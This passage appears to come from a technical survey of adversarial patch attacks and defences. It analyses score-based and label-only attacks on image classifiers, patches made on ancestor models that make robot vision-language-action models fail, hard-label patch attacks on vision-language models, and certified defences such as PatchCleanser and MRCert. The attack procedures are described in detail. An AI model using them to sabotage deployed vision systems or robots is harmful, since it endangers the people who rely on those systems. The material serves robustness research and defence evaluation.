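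5. After 10,000 rounds of steps 3 and 4, draw 30 new pictures and positions and continue with the same patch.

The attacker can't choose where a universal patch will land, so none of the proposals move it. The redrawing in step 5 keeps the patch from overfitting to 30 particular pictures, since the search uses 300 pictures in total over 100,000 rounds.

The paper starts with α at 0.05, so the first proposals recolour 11 by 11 squares. With the rounding in Croce and colleagues' code, the squares shrink to single pixels just after round 10,000, when the second batch of pictures arrives. Only the first 30 pictures therefore shape the patch's coarse pattern, and the other 270 affect little more than single-pixel changes. The code's example command sets α to 0.3 instead, so the squares start at 27 by 27 and don't reach single pixels until round 60,000. That might produce patches that work on more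 pictures, but the paper doesn't compare the two settings.

### Results on VGG and ResNet

Croce and colleagues made a patch for each of ten random target classes and tested each patch on 500 pictures, at 100 random positions per picture. The attacks that estimate gradients used the same 30-picture scheme. The number after ± is the standard deviation over three seeds.

| Attack | VGG | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
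| PGD, transferred from the other network | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| PGD with estimated gradients | 35.1% | 15.5% |
| ZO-AdaMM | 45.8% | 6.0% |
| Sparse-RS + SignHunter | 63.9% | 13.8% |
| Sparse-RS + Square Attack | 72.9% ± 3.6 | 29.6% ± 5.6 |
| Patch-RS | 70.8% ± 1.3 | 30.4% ± 8.0 |

Patch-RS and the Square Attack version are too close to rank, since each is ahead on one network by less than the variation between seeds. Both have about twice the success rate of PGD with estimated gradients. On VGG their lead over PGD is more than 35 points, which is hard to explain by chance. On ResNet the lead is less certain, because it is about 15 points and Patch-RS varies by 8 points between seeds.

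All three Sparse-RS versions beat the other methods by a large margin on VGG, the only network in the paper's main table. Croce and colleagues make this claim without restricting it to VGG, but on ResNet, whose results are in the appendix, the SignHunter version does slightly worse than PGD with estimated gradients.

Even the best searches do much worse than white-box attacks. Patches made on ResNet with exact gradients reached 94.9% on new images, about 65 points more than Patch-RS.

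### The spread between target classes

The ResNet averages combine classes that almost always work with classes that never do.

| Target class | Patch-RS, VGG | Patch-RS, ResNet | SignHunter version, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital clock | 97.0% | 92.5% | 90.5% |
| Rottweiler | 83.4% | 44.4% | 0.2% |
| Slug | 68.1% | 44.2% | 27.9% |
| Bluetick (a hound) | 85.0% | 40.9% | 0.0% |
| Whippet | 52.7% | 35.4% | 0.1% |
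| Waffle iron | 74.7% | 18.6% | 17.4% |
| Polecat | 47.1% | 15.0% | 0.1% |
| Lakeland terrier | 76.1% | 12.2% | 0.5% |
| Butcher shop | 44.1% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| Colobus (a monkey) | 80.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Excluding the digital clock class lowers the Patch-RS average on ResNet from 30.4% to 23.5% and the SignHunter average from 13.8% to 5.3%, so most of SignHunter's success on ResNet comes from that one class. Because the results vary so widely between classes and the average covers only ten of the 1,000, another random draw of classes could easily move the Patch-RS average by nine points.

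An attacker who will accept any fixed wrong class would choose "digital clock" and succeed more than 90% of the time. An attacker who needs "colobus" would fail on ResNet but succeed 80% of the time on VGG, so the difficulty of that target depends on the model.

Results also depend on luck. The Rottweiler patches on ResNet averaged 44.4% over three seeds with a standard deviation of 29.3 points, so at least one run must have exceeded 60%. An attacker could make several patches, test them on new pictures and keep the best, but this would take several times as much work.

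The results for frames, which have a fixed position, hint at how much random placement lowers a patch's success rate. On ResNet, random search for frames 6 pixels wide succeeded 65.3% of the time on average, and 91.6% of the time for "butcher shop", where patches succeeded 1.0% of the time. But the frame has about twice as many pixels as the patch, and on VGG it did worse (55.5%), so the fixed position can't fully explain the difference.

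### 100,000 queries or three million?

The paper gives two different query budgets. The main text lists 100,000 queries in total, with new images every 10,000 queries. The appendix lists 100,000 iterations of 30 queries each, or three million queries.

| | If the budget is 100,000 queries | If it is 100,000 iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Colour proposals | 3,333 | 100,000 |
| Proposals per batch of pictures | 333 | 10,000 |
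| Evaluations of a single picture | 100,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Time at ten evaluations a second | under 3 hours | about 3.5 days |

The code of Croce and colleagues supports the larger number. The example command sets "n_queries" to 100,000, but the loop for universal patches runs that many times and evaluates the whole batch of 30 pictures each time. The loop never stops early, so every patch uses the full budget.

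The code may not be the exact version that produced the published results. When it starts making single-pixel changes, it passes a colour to a function that expects array dimensions, which would normally stop the program with an error.

The comparison between attacks is probably still fair. Croce and colleagues count each of ZO-AdaMM's ten perturbations per step as one query, although each presumably has to run on all 30 pictures. If so, every attack in the table had 100,000 passes over a batch, and the count understates only the number of queries a real attacker would make, by a factor of 30.

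An image-specific patch takes far fewer queries. Based on the average for a targeted Patch-RS attack with a 40 by 40 patch, three million queries would be enough to attack about 130 images on VGG or 100 on ResNet, so a universal patch saves queries only if the attacker uses it on more images than that. The attacker also doesn't need those images in advance to make a universal patch.

### Does transfer still fail?

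Transfer between VGG and ResNet may be an unusually hard test, because the attacker makes the patch on just one network. A common remedy is to use several, so that the patch can't rely on the quirks of any one of them. The loss then adds up over models as well as pictures:

L_ens(δ) = Σ_m Σ_j L_CE(f_m(x̃_j), t)

where f_m is model number m. Brown and colleagues made patches on four networks and tested them on a fifth. They found that the patch had to be much larger than an image-specific white-box attack needs. According to Croce and colleagues, the success rate in that test was also low for patches covering 5% of the picture.

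*ImageNet-Patch* repeated the idea on a larger scale. Its ten 50 by 50 patches come from an ensemble of three older networks, AlexNet, ResNet18 and SqueezeNet, and its tests cover 127 models. Three ordinary networks outside the ensemble predicted the target class less often than the ensemble did. But the target was frequently among their top five or ten classes, so the patches often raised its score without making it the top prediction. Adversarially trained networks made more mistakes when the patch was present, but they almost never predicted the target class.

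These tests are slightly easier than those of Croce and colleagues because the patches stay within 68 pixels of the centre, which rules out the outer 39% of positions. They still suggest that a patch transferred to an unfamiliar classifier can often change its prediction but can rarely force a particular one.

### Patches made on an ancestor model

Transfer works better when the target model was built from the surrogate. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (Pang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) attacks vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take a camera image and a written instruction and output a robot's next movement. Developers usually make a VLA by fine-tuning a public vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and outputs text. Pang and colleagues call this VLM the ancestor.

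The attacker has the ancestor's weights and a public collection of images with instructions, but can't query the VLA. The patch is a 50 by 50 square at a random position in the camera image. It only has to make the robot fail at its task, so the attack is untargeted.

Two of the victims, OpenVLA and UniVLA, descend from a VLM called Prismatic-7B. Prismatic divides the picture into a 16 by 16 grid and turns each of the 256 cells into a list of numbers called a visual token. Write cᵢ for the token of cell i in the clean picture and aᵢ for the same cell's token in the patched picture, both scaled to length 1. The attacker minimises

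L_VIS = mean over i of log[exp(cᵢ·aᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cᵢ·aⱼ/τ)] + 2 · mean over i of cᵢ·aᵢ

where τ is a constant that controls how sharply the first term distinguishes between cells. That term falls when a clean token resembles the patched tokens of other cells more than its own, so it scrambles the model's record of what is where. It wouldn't register a shift that moved all the patched tokens away together, so the last term reduces the resemblance directly. An upright patch touches at most 25 of the 256 cells. Most of the loss therefore comes from cells that the patch can affect only indirectly, as the network mixes information between cells.

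Another loss acts on a middle layer of the language model, where it weakens the traces of objects, attributes and spatial relations relevant to the instruction. The joint attack starts with L_VIS and adds this loss after 300 steps, once the clean and patched tokens are different enough. This delay made the attack stronger. OpenVLA completed 47.0% of one set of tasks when Pang and colleagues used both losses from the start, but only 39.0% when they added the second loss later.

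The table shows how often the robots completed their tasks in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four sets of tasks. Lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The third victim, π0.5, was built from a different VLM, PaliGemma-3B, and the patches used against it were made with that VLM.

| Patch | OpenVLA | UniVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.75% | 93.08% | 96.6% |
| Random noise | 48.98% | 67.55% | 94.6% |
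| Plain grey | 48.15% | 74.35% | 94.4% |
| Joint attack on the ancestor | 33.20% | 45.95% | 93.6% |

The joint attack lowers OpenVLA's success rate by 35.6 points, but a patch of random noise lowers it by 19.8, so more than half of the drop comes from having any patch in view. Optimising the pattern lowers success by a further 15.8 points on OpenVLA and 21.6 on UniVLA. The attacker doesn't need to know the robot's surroundings, because patches trained on real-world images from another dataset worked almost as well.

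The evidence is weak for Pang and colleagues' claim that the attack is strongest on tasks that depend on locating an object precisely. On OpenVLA, the attack reduced success by 27.2 points more than random noise did on those tasks, and by only 8.3 points more on long sequences of actions. But noise alone had already reduced success on the long tasks to 21.5%, so the attack could not have lowered it by more than another 21.5 points. Relative to success under noise, the two reductions are almost the same, at 41% and 39%. On UniVLA, the attack's advantage over noise is slightly larger on the long tasks even in points.

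### Why shared ancestry helps

VGG and ResNet learned from the same photographs, but they have different architectures and separately trained weights, so a pattern that strongly activates a feature in one may have no effect on the other. A vision-language-action model (VLA), by contrast, starts from the weights of a pretrained model, and developers fine-tune it on a much smaller and narrower set of robot data. If much of the pretrained model's visual processing survives fine-tuning, an attack on that model is close to a white-box attack on part of the VLA.

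Pang and colleagues tested this by making patches for OpenVLA on models it wasn't built from. Patches made on LLaVA-1.5, which shares OpenVLA's underlying language model but not its image encoder, left OpenVLA's success rate at 43.8%, compared with 33.2% for patches made on its ancestor. Patches made on PaliGemma left it at 48.7%, no better than noise. Using a related model therefore helps, but sharing only the language model isn't enough to match the ancestor.

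A shared base model doesn't fully explain why these results differ from the classifier results, because the attacks' goals also differ. Disrupting a robot is easier than making a classifier give one chosen answer out of 1,000, and *ImageNet-Patch* found that disruption transfers better even between unrelated classifiers. A cleaner test would be to make a targeted patch on a public image model and try it on classifiers fine-tuned from that model.

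Making the patch on the target's own ancestor doesn't guarantee success either. With the best patch made on PaliGemma, π0.5 still succeeded 92.2% of the time. Pang and colleagues suggest two reasons: training changed a large share of PaliGemma's weights, and π0.5 produces its movements by repeatedly refining a noisy first draft, which may smooth out the disturbance. They don't test these explanations separately, and π0.5 also loses only two points to random noise, so it may just cope well with blocked views. A patch made with full access to OpenVLA reduced π0.5's success to 82.9%, even though the two models have different ancestors.

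The attacker must also know or guess which public model the developers started from. Pang and colleagues pasted their patches digitally into the camera images and didn't test a physical robot, so we don't know how much of the effect would remain if the patches were printed.

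## What can an attacker do who sees only the predicted label?

A label-only attacker can query the victim model, unlike one who makes a patch on an ancestor model, but each query returns only the predicted class. Search methods that rely on scores mostly fail here. The attackers who succeed change the task, either by allowing a much larger patch or by testing one patch on many images at once.

### Why random search stalls

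Without scores, the loss can take only two values, say 1 while the predicted label is right and 0 once it is wrong. Patch-RS keeps a proposal only if the loss falls, so it rejects every proposal until one changes the label. Until then, each proposal is a change to the same starting mosaic.

Most of its 10,000 queries then go to single-pixel changes, so the attacker tests thousands of near-copies of a random patch.

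Accepting ties would let the patch change, but in no particular direction. The attacker could also estimate a score by querying noisy copies of each patch and counting the wrong labels. With 100 copies per patch, 10,000 queries test only 100 patches. While the patch is far from working, all 100 copies get the right label, so the count stays at zero.

### Starting from a patch that works

Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by starting with a patch that already fools the model. Their attack, DevoPatch, pastes in a rectangle from a photograph of another class, large enough that the model gives the wrong label. The attacker then shrinks the rectangle as long as the label stays wrong.

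In the formula for the patched picture, the other photograph, x_t, replaces the colours δ. The attacker chooses only two opposite corners of the rectangle, which are four whole numbers. These also determine its colours, because the rectangle shows whatever x_t has at the same place. A 224 by 224 picture has about 620 million such rectangles, far fewer than the 10^361 colourings that Patch-RS can give a 20 by 20 patch in one position.

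The search minimises

g(x̃) = the number of changed pixels if the model gives the wanted label, and ∞ otherwise

In an untargeted attack, any wrong label counts as success. Without a score, the attacker guides the search by the patch's area, which can be calculated without the model and distinguishes between two patches that both work. The attacker uses the label only to check whether a candidate is allowed.

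This is no longer the square patch problem, because the patch can be any rectangle and its size isn't fixed.

### One step of the search

DevoPatch uses differential evolution, which keeps a group of candidates, here ten rectangles, and makes new ones from the differences between old ones. For each starting rectangle, the attacker picks one corner at random from the top left 78 by 78 pixels and the opposite corner from a similar region at the bottom right, so the rectangle covers about 42% of the picture on average. If a rectangle doesn't produce the wanted label, the attacker picks another, and after about ten failures pastes in almost the whole of x_t.

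In the made-up example step below, the attacker subtracts one random member of the group from another, adds the result to the smallest rectangle, and then shifts each coordinate by −1, 0 or 1 at random.

| | Top | Left | Bottom | Right | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest rectangle | 60 | 70 | 150 | 160 | 8,100 |
| Rectangle A | 62 | 66 | 152 | 160 | 8,460 |
| Rectangle B | 58 | 69 | 155 | 163 | 9,118 |
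| A − B | 4 | −3 | −3 | −3 | |
| Smallest + (A − B) | 64 | 67 | 147 | 157 | 7,470 |
| Random shift | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | |
| New rectangle | 65 | 67 | 146 | 157 | 7,290 |

The attacker now queries the model. If the model still predicts the wanted label, the new rectangle replaces the largest one in the group and becomes the new smallest. Otherwise, the attacker discards the new rectangle. A new rectangle only has to beat the largest member, which keeps some variety in the group.

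The published procedure queries the model before it compares sizes. The attacker knows each candidate's size in advance, so skipping every candidate at least as large as the largest member would save queries with no downside.

The full rule multiplies A − B by a mutation rate γ. Chen and colleagues keep γ to whole numbers because the rectangles often differ by a single pixel late in the search, and half a pixel could round to no change. They chose γ = 1, which gave an average area of 10.00% after about 1,350 queries in untargeted attacks. With γ = 4, the area fell to 6.91%, but the search took about 7,080 queries. An attacker with 10,000 queries available would therefore get a smaller patch by using γ = 4.

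### Results on ImageNet

Chen and colleagues attacked 1,000 correctly classified pictures, using 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 50,000 for targeted ones. The table gives their results on ResNet-152. The last row shows the single-colour rectangle attack from *PatchAttack*.

| Attack | Untargeted success | Average area | Average queries | Targeted success | Average area | Average queries |
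|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DevoPatch | 100% | 10.00% | 1,350 | 100% | 23.78% | 1,262 |
| TPA | 84.8% | 10.05% | 2,768 | 82.0% | 24.12% | 12,614 |
| Patch-RS | 55.4% | 10.05% | 4,754 | 0.1% | 24.12% | 49,950 |
| Single-colour rectangles | 99.5% | 14.10% | 10,000 | 1.8% | 35.87% | 50,000 |

DevoPatch's 100% success rate means little by itself, because the model classifies x_t correctly and pasting in nearly all of it almost guarantees a success before the search begins. A better measure of the attack is how far the attacker can shrink the rectangle.

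By that measure, hiding the scores makes the attack much harder. The average untargeted rectangle has more than 12 times the area of the 0.8% squares in the score-based tests by Croce and colleagues, and three times the area of the 3.2% squares in the CamoPatch tests. The average targeted rectangle has the same area as a 109 by 109 square, over seven times the 3.2% that Croce and colleagues allow for targeted attacks. A patch of that size can hide the object and show a recognisable part of another, so a person might also name the picture differently.

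Attacks on other architectures needed somewhat larger patches. On ViT-B, the average patch size was 13.84% for untargeted attacks and 25.99% for targeted ones. On Mixer-B, a network without convolutions or attention, the averages were 14.76% and 25.54%.

Chen and colleagues count DevoPatch's queries only up to the point where the rectangle reached its smallest size, although the search then continued. An attacker at query 1,350 can't be sure that more queries won't find a smaller rectangle.

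Much of an untargeted attack's effect comes from covering part of the picture. When Chen and colleagues replaced the photograph x_t with a plain colour, DevoPatch still succeeded on practically every picture, with average patch areas of 13.5% to 15.3% of the picture. Using a real photograph reduces the patch area by a quarter to a third. Targeted attacks need the photograph, because plain colours rarely produced a chosen class.

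The photograph can come from outside ImageNet. In a smaller test with pictures from the internet, the average area on ResNet-152 was 10.5% for untargeted attacks and 25.6% for targeted ones, close to the figures for ImageNet photographs. So the attacker needs only one picture that the model assigns to the target class, while TPA needs a dictionary of textures.

### How fair is the comparison with Patch-RS?

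Patch-RS needs scores, so Chen and colleagues used label smoothing to turn each predicted label into a set of scores. With 1,000 classes and their smoothing setting of 0.1, the usual form of label smoothing gives the predicted class a score of 0.9001 and every other class 0.0001.

These numbers look like scores but contain only the label. The margin loss is 0.9 for every picture the model still gets right and −0.9 for every one it gets wrong. In a targeted attack, treating the numbers as probabilities gives a cross-entropy loss of 9.21 for every prediction except the target, so a patch that leaves the target class in second place gets the same loss as one that leaves it in last place.

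The query counts are consistent with a search that can't build on partial progress. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, failures contribute 4,460 of the 4,754 queries that Patch-RS averages per attack, and successful attacks averaged about 530 queries. Most successes therefore probably came early, while the proposals were still large enough for a single one to change the label.

With access to only the predicted label, Patch-RS succeeded in targeted attacks on one picture in 1,000, using a patch that covered 24% of the area. In the experiment by Croce and colleagues, with access to the scores, it reached the target on 55.6% of pictures for ResNet-50, using the same number of queries and a patch less than a seventh as large. The networks differ, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

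The comparison is good evidence that an attacker can't use Patch-RS unchanged once the scores are hidden. It doesn't show that DevoPatch is the better search when scores are available, because DevoPatch doesn't use them. *RLGPA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026), a paper on label-only attacks that change scattered pixels, leaves Sparse-RS and similar attacks out of its query comparisons because a score contains more information than a label.

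Even among label-only attackers, the test favours DevoPatch. Patch-RS had to use a patch of 10.05% on every picture, while DevoPatch only had to average 10.00%. Suppose three pictures need patches of 3%, 7% and 20%. DevoPatch succeeds on all three with an average of 10%, but an equally good attack with a fixed 10% patch fails on the third. A fairer test would count how often DevoPatch succeeds with a patch below a given size. That would also show how often it succeeds with a patch of 3.2% or less, which the averages don't.

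Without scores, the single-colour rectangles still had a high untargeted success rate, but they covered more area. The reward for placing them includes an area penalty, which the attacker can calculate without the model, as with DevoPatch.

### Label-only universal patches

A label-only attacker building a universal patch can recover part of the missing signal by counting wrong labels across many pictures. If the attacker tests each patch on 100 pictures, a change to the patch that raises the count from 12 to 15 is visible progress.

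*Hard-label Black-box Universal Adversarial Patch Attack* (Tao, An and colleagues, 2023) uses this count in an attack called HARDBEAT. Its patches are universal in a narrower sense than those of Croce and colleagues, since each one only has to make the classifier label pictures of one class, such as frogs, as another, such as birds. The patch is a 7 by 7 pixel square on a 32 by 32 picture, or 4.79% of the area. The attacker has 100 pictures of the first class and 50,000 queries. The attack works as follows.

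1. Try random patches at random positions. The attacker draws each colour value between −4 and 4 and clips it to the range from 0 to 1, so seven values in eight end up at one of the extremes. The later tries stay within two pixels of the best position found so far.
2. Fix the position and improve the colours with random noise.
3. Choose a patch to work on, which may be the current one or one of the four most successful so far. Sometimes, blend the chosen patch with a similar one that also did well, in case a better patch lies between them.
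4. Add small random noise patterns to the patch and record which ones make the model predict the target class on each picture. Move the colours towards the patterns that did and away from those that didn't.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the queries run out.

Step 4 resembles the gradient estimates in black-box LOAP but uses a yes or no in place of each loss difference. Different pictures can require opposite changes to the patch, so HARDBEAT gives more weight to pictures on which the target label has become more common since the last estimate. It reduces the weight of pictures that already get the target label every time.

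Tao and colleagues tested every pair of classes on several small-image datasets. The table shows how many of the 90 pairs exceeded each success rate on new pictures, for ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of images of house numbers. HSJA (HopSkipJumpAttack) is an older label-only attack that Tao and colleagues adapted to patches.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, over 90% | CIFAR-10, over 50% | SVHN, over 90% | SVHN, over 50% |
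|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARDBEAT | 7 | 25 | 4 | 34 |
| Sparse-RS, labels only | 3 | 9 | 0 | 4 |
| HSJA | 0 | 7 | 0 | 9 |

HARDBEAT clearly does best, but it still does poorly on most pairs. On CIFAR-10, its success rate never got above 10% for 30 of the 90 pairs. Tao and colleagues found that on the hardest pairs, none of the random noise patterns produced the target label, so the count stayed flat, as it does for a single picture. They add that white-box attacks also do poorly on those pairs, so the lack of scores isn't the only obstacle.

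Weighting the pictures, blending old patches and using more pictures all helped the attack. With both techniques and 100 pictures, 25 CIFAR-10 pairs passed 50%. Only 9 did without weighting, 14 without blending, and 12 with ten pictures instead of 100.

Sparse-RS found three patches on CIFAR-10 that worked over 90% of the time, so random search can work when it can count labels over many pictures. Tao and colleagues describe their version as changing randomly selected pixels. Patch-RS recolours whole squares, and if their version didn't, the table may understate what random search can do here.

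HARDBEAT and HSJA were also tested on digit classifiers trained on two commercial services, Microsoft Azure and Clarifai, using ten pictures and 240 queries per patch. HARDBEAT succeeded 74% of the time on average on each service, against 60% for HSJA on Azure and 53% on Clarifai. HARDBEAT's result is surprisingly good, because only 14 of 90 pairs on the local SVHN network passed 70%, with 200 times as many queries. The averages cover just ten pairs per service, which may have been easy ones, and the services' models may also have been easier to fool.

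### Label-only attacks in 2025 and 2026

There seems to be no label-only attack from 2025 or 2026 that fools an image classifier with a single square patch. Recent patch attacks such as PatchBandit, by MohajerAnsari and colleagues, need confidence scores, and recent label-only attacks instead change scattered pixels or target other kinds of model.

RLGPA, by Zhou and colleagues, follows the same principle as DevoPatch. It starts from a picture that already gets the wrong label and restores the original colour values in groups, keeping each change only if the picture still gets the wrong label. A reinforcement-learning agent chooses the size of the groups and the order in which to test them. On ResNet-50, with 20,000 queries, the median targeted attack ended with 0.34% of the colour values changed.

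DevoPatch needed 23.8% of the picture for the same goal, about 70 times as much. Both attackers only choose which parts of a wrongly labelled picture to keep, so much of the difference probably comes from having to keep the pixels in one rectangle. The factor is rough because the networks and query counts differ, and one figure is a median while the other is an average.

*SegPAR* (2026) attacks semantic segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel, by changing a small number of pixels. These models return thousands of labels per query, so an attacker can measure partial progress by counting how many of them have changed.

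Vision-language models give an attacker even more information, because they answer in sentences. In *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs*, Ai, Chen and colleagues (2026) divide the picture into a grid and black out one cell at a time to see which cell changes the answer most. They measure the change with CLIP, a separate network that can compare the meanings of two texts. The attacker replaces the most sensitive cell with noise, tries random changes to it, and adjusts it towards those that move the answer in the wanted direction. If one cell isn't enough, the attacker adds more. Ai and colleagues call this a hard-label attack because it uses only the model's output. But the similarity between two sentences can change by small amounts, so the attacker gets a gradual signal that a single class label doesn't provide.

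## What do these attacks show about models built to resist patches?

If Patch-RS finds a square that fools a defended model on some picture, the model is vulnerable on that picture. If Patch-RS fails, a working square may still exist, because the search may have missed it. An attack therefore gives only an upper limit on how well a defence works. Some defences come with a proof, which gives a lower limit:

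certified accuracy ≤ accuracy against the best possible patch ≤ accuracy after any one attack

All three numbers have to refer to the same defence, pictures and patch size.

The upper limit can be very loose. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) reports that Square Attack, which makes small changes to the whole picture, succeeded on 45.8% of CIFAR-10 pictures against a defence called AAA. A version of the attack adapted to the defence succeeded on 81.4% against the same model.

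### Black-box attacks on your own model

A developer who has the weights can run white-box LOAP, which beat Patch-RS on undefended networks. A black-box attack is still worth running, because a defence can make gradients useless without removing the weakness. For example, if a defence rounds every colour to one of four levels before the image reaches the network, a tiny change of colour usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The rounding wouldn't hinder Patch-RS, because that attack uses only the extreme colours, which rounding doesn't change.

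Croce and colleagues found a similar gap between white-box and black-box attacks when they changed 24 scattered pixels in CIFAR-10 images. They attacked two networks trained to resist other kinds of adversarial example. The networks misclassified 68.7% and 72.7% of images under white-box PGD, and 85.7% and 81.0% under black-box random search. They attribute the gap to the threat model rather than the defence, because gradient steps work poorly when the attacker has to choose which pixels to change. Still, a developer who ran only the white-box attack would have overestimated the first network's accuracy under attack by 17 points.

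### Training on patches

Rao and colleagues designed their location-optimised attack partly to train networks against it. The aim is to find network weights θ that solve

min over θ of E[max over M, δ of L(f_θ(x̃), y)]

The inner maximum is the attacker's search for the patch position and colours that raise the loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training on patched pictures. Moving the patch during training matters because a network trained only on patches in one corner could learn to ignore that corner.

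Nobody can find the exact worst-case patch during training, so the network learns to resist the patches that a short attack finds. A longer attack may find other patches that fool it, as happened when Rao and colleagues attacked a patch-trained network for 1,000 steps instead of 100.

Williams and Li tested CamoPatch on three defended ImageNet models, none of which was trained against patches. Two were adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public library of robust classifiers. Salman and colleagues had trained both to withstand small changes to the whole image. The third was a BagNet protected by the certified defence from *PatchGuard* (2020).

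The table shows the accuracy left after untargeted attacks with a 40 by 40 patch and 10,000 queries, on pictures that each model had classified correctly.

| Attack | ResNet-50, adversarially trained | WideResNet-50-2, adversarially trained | BagNet with PatchGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CamoPatch | 6.0% | 13.0% | 3.2% |
| Patch-RS | 12.0% | 14.4% | 5.8% |
| OPA | 24.8% | 36.9% | 57.9% |
| TPA | 34.8% | 51.7% | 32.9% |
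| Adv-Watermark | 44.0% | 52.0% | 42.0% |
| LOAP with GE | 48.9% | 38.9% | 72.8% |

The undefended ResNet-50 kept 10.0% against CamoPatch and 15.9% against Patch-RS, and the adversarially trained one did slightly worse against both. Each network was tested on its own set of pictures, so a gap of four points may mean little, but there is no sign that adversarial training protects against patches.

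Williams and Li suggest that the WideResNet architecture is inherently more robust, because it did better than the ResNet-50 after the same kind of training. The evidence for this is weak, because the WideResNet's lead is 7 points under CamoPatch but only 2.4 under Patch-RS, and the ResNet-50 does better under LOAP with GE.

The PatchGuard column shows that a weak attack can make a model look far more robust than it is. LOAP with GE left 72.8% of the accuracy, while Patch-RS, with the same patch size and number of queries, left 5.8%.

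### How a guarantee covers every patch

The PatchGuard results are also strange, because the defence's guarantee should have prevented many of these successful attacks. PatchCleanser, a 2022 defence by Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, has the easiest guarantee of this kind to follow. Zhou and colleagues describe its two-mask scheme and extend it in their defence, MRCert.

The defender first chooses a set of masks, which blank out parts of the picture, so that at least one mask completely covers the patch wherever it is. For a 40 by 40 pixel patch on a 224 by 224 pixel picture, 36 masks of 70 by 70 pixels are enough. The patch can start in 185 places along each side of the picture, and one mask covers it in 31 of them, so the defender needs six mask positions per side, arranged in a 6 by 6 grid.

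To classify a picture, the defender follows these steps.

1. Classify it without a mask, then with each of the 36 masks.
2. If all the labels agree, return that label.
3. Otherwise, take each mask that changed the label, keep it in place, and add every other mask in turn as a second one.
4. If the label stays the same for every second mask, return it.
5. If no mask passes this test, return the label of the unmasked picture.

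The defender certifies a clean picture by checking that the network gives the true label under each mask alone and under each pair of masks. With 36 masks, that takes 36 + 630 = 666 evaluations.

Suppose an attacker adds a patch to a certified picture. Some mask, C, covers the patch completely. With C in place, the patched and clean pictures are identical, so the network gives the true label. It still gives that label after the defender adds any second mask, because the certificate covers every pair of masks.

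If the patch changes the unmasked label, C restores the true label and passes step 4, so the defender returns the true label. Any other mask D that leaves the patch visible and produces a wrong label fails step 4, because adding C hides the patch and restores the true label. If the patch doesn't change the unmasked label, any mask that does change it fails step 4 for the same reason, and step 5 returns the true label.

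The argument doesn't depend on the patch's colours, so the 666 evaluations cover every colouring at all 34,225 positions, as well as every smaller square. They also cover patches from attacks that nobody has invented yet, an advantage of certified defences that *PatchDEMUX* (2025) emphasises.

The guarantee applies only to pictures that pass the check, and only to one patch. It doesn't cover attacks such as TPA that add several patches. Defenders can use more masks, but the network then has to recognise pictures with much more of their area hidden. Zhou and colleagues report that PatchCURE, a faster successor of PatchCleanser, couldn't certify any 224 by 224 picture against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels.

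### Why the PatchGuard results don't fit the proof

PatchGuard masks part of the network's evidence rather than part of the image. In its default ImageNet version, a BagNet computes evidence for each class from a 26 by 26 grid of small regions, each 17 pixels wide, and adds it up. A small patch can affect only a few neighbouring regions. For each class, PatchGuard deletes the window of regions with the most evidence before adding up the rest. If an attacker's patch adds strong evidence for "toaster", PatchGuard deletes most or all of that evidence.

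The proof requires a window large enough to contain every region that the patch touches. Its side, counted in regions, is

w = ⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉

where p is the side of the patch, r the side of a region and s the distance between neighbouring regions. With 26 regions across 224 pixels, s is 8.

*PatchGuard* reports a certified accuracy of 19.7% on ImageNet for patches covering 3% of the image. A 40 by 40 patch covers 3.2% but needs the same 7 by 7 window, so the guarantee should still hold. Clean accuracy in this setting is 54.1%, which means that about 36% (19.7/54.1) of the correctly classified images are certified. No attack should therefore reduce accuracy on correctly classified images below about 36%, yet CamoPatch reduced it to 3.2% and Patch-RS to 5.8%.

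A likely explanation is that Williams and Li used a window that was too small. They report the model's clean accuracy as 55.1%, the figure in *PatchGuard* for patches covering 1% of the picture. That setting uses a 5 by 5 window, but a 40 by 40 patch can affect a 7 by 7 block of regions. The defence would then delete at most 25 of the 49 affected regions and leave the attacker at least 24.

Williams and Li also call the network BagNet9, a version with smaller regions than the default, so the exact setup is uncertain. The code could also contain an error. But if the window was too small, the results show what happens when a patch is larger than the defender planned for, and they don't contradict the proof.

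### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Certified defences have improved a great deal since PatchGuard. The table gives results on ImageNet for a square patch covering about 2% of the image. All the defences except PatchGuard use vision transformers. The figures for PatchCleanser and CertMask come from *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), and those for PatchCURE and MRCert come from Zhou and colleagues.

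| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| PatchCleanser | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% |
| CertMask | 84.5% | 75.5% |

MRCert has a lower certified accuracy than PatchCURE because its guarantee is stronger. PatchCleanser's proof starts from the clean picture, but a deployed system may receive a picture that already contains a patch. PatchCleanser can then return the right label without a way to confirm that the label is guaranteed. Zhou and colleagues prove that if a patch on a certified picture changes the label the model gives without masks, the older two-mask methods can't certify the patched picture.

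MRCert solves this by checking combinations of up to four masks. In a test with real 32 by 32 patches, it certified the correct label for 24.8% of the pictures where the patch had fooled the unprotected network, while PatchCURE certified none. With 16 by 16 patches, MRCert certified 35.1%.

CertMask has the highest number in the table, but its guarantee is less certain. It uses only one round of masks, placed so that exactly k of them cover any patch. If the labels disagree, it returns the class that appears exactly k times, and otherwise the most common class. Lyu and colleagues' theorems are about how many masks cover the patch, which isn't enough to show that this rule picks the right label.

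Suppose there are 100 masks and six cover the patch. The network gives the true label for those six, and the patch may influence the other 94 labels. If one of those 94 is also the true label, the true class appears seven times instead of six, and the defence falls back on the most common class, which could be the attacker's. PatchCleanser's second round rules out this kind of failure, so CertMask's 13-point lead should count as a claim until a proof also covers the voting rule.

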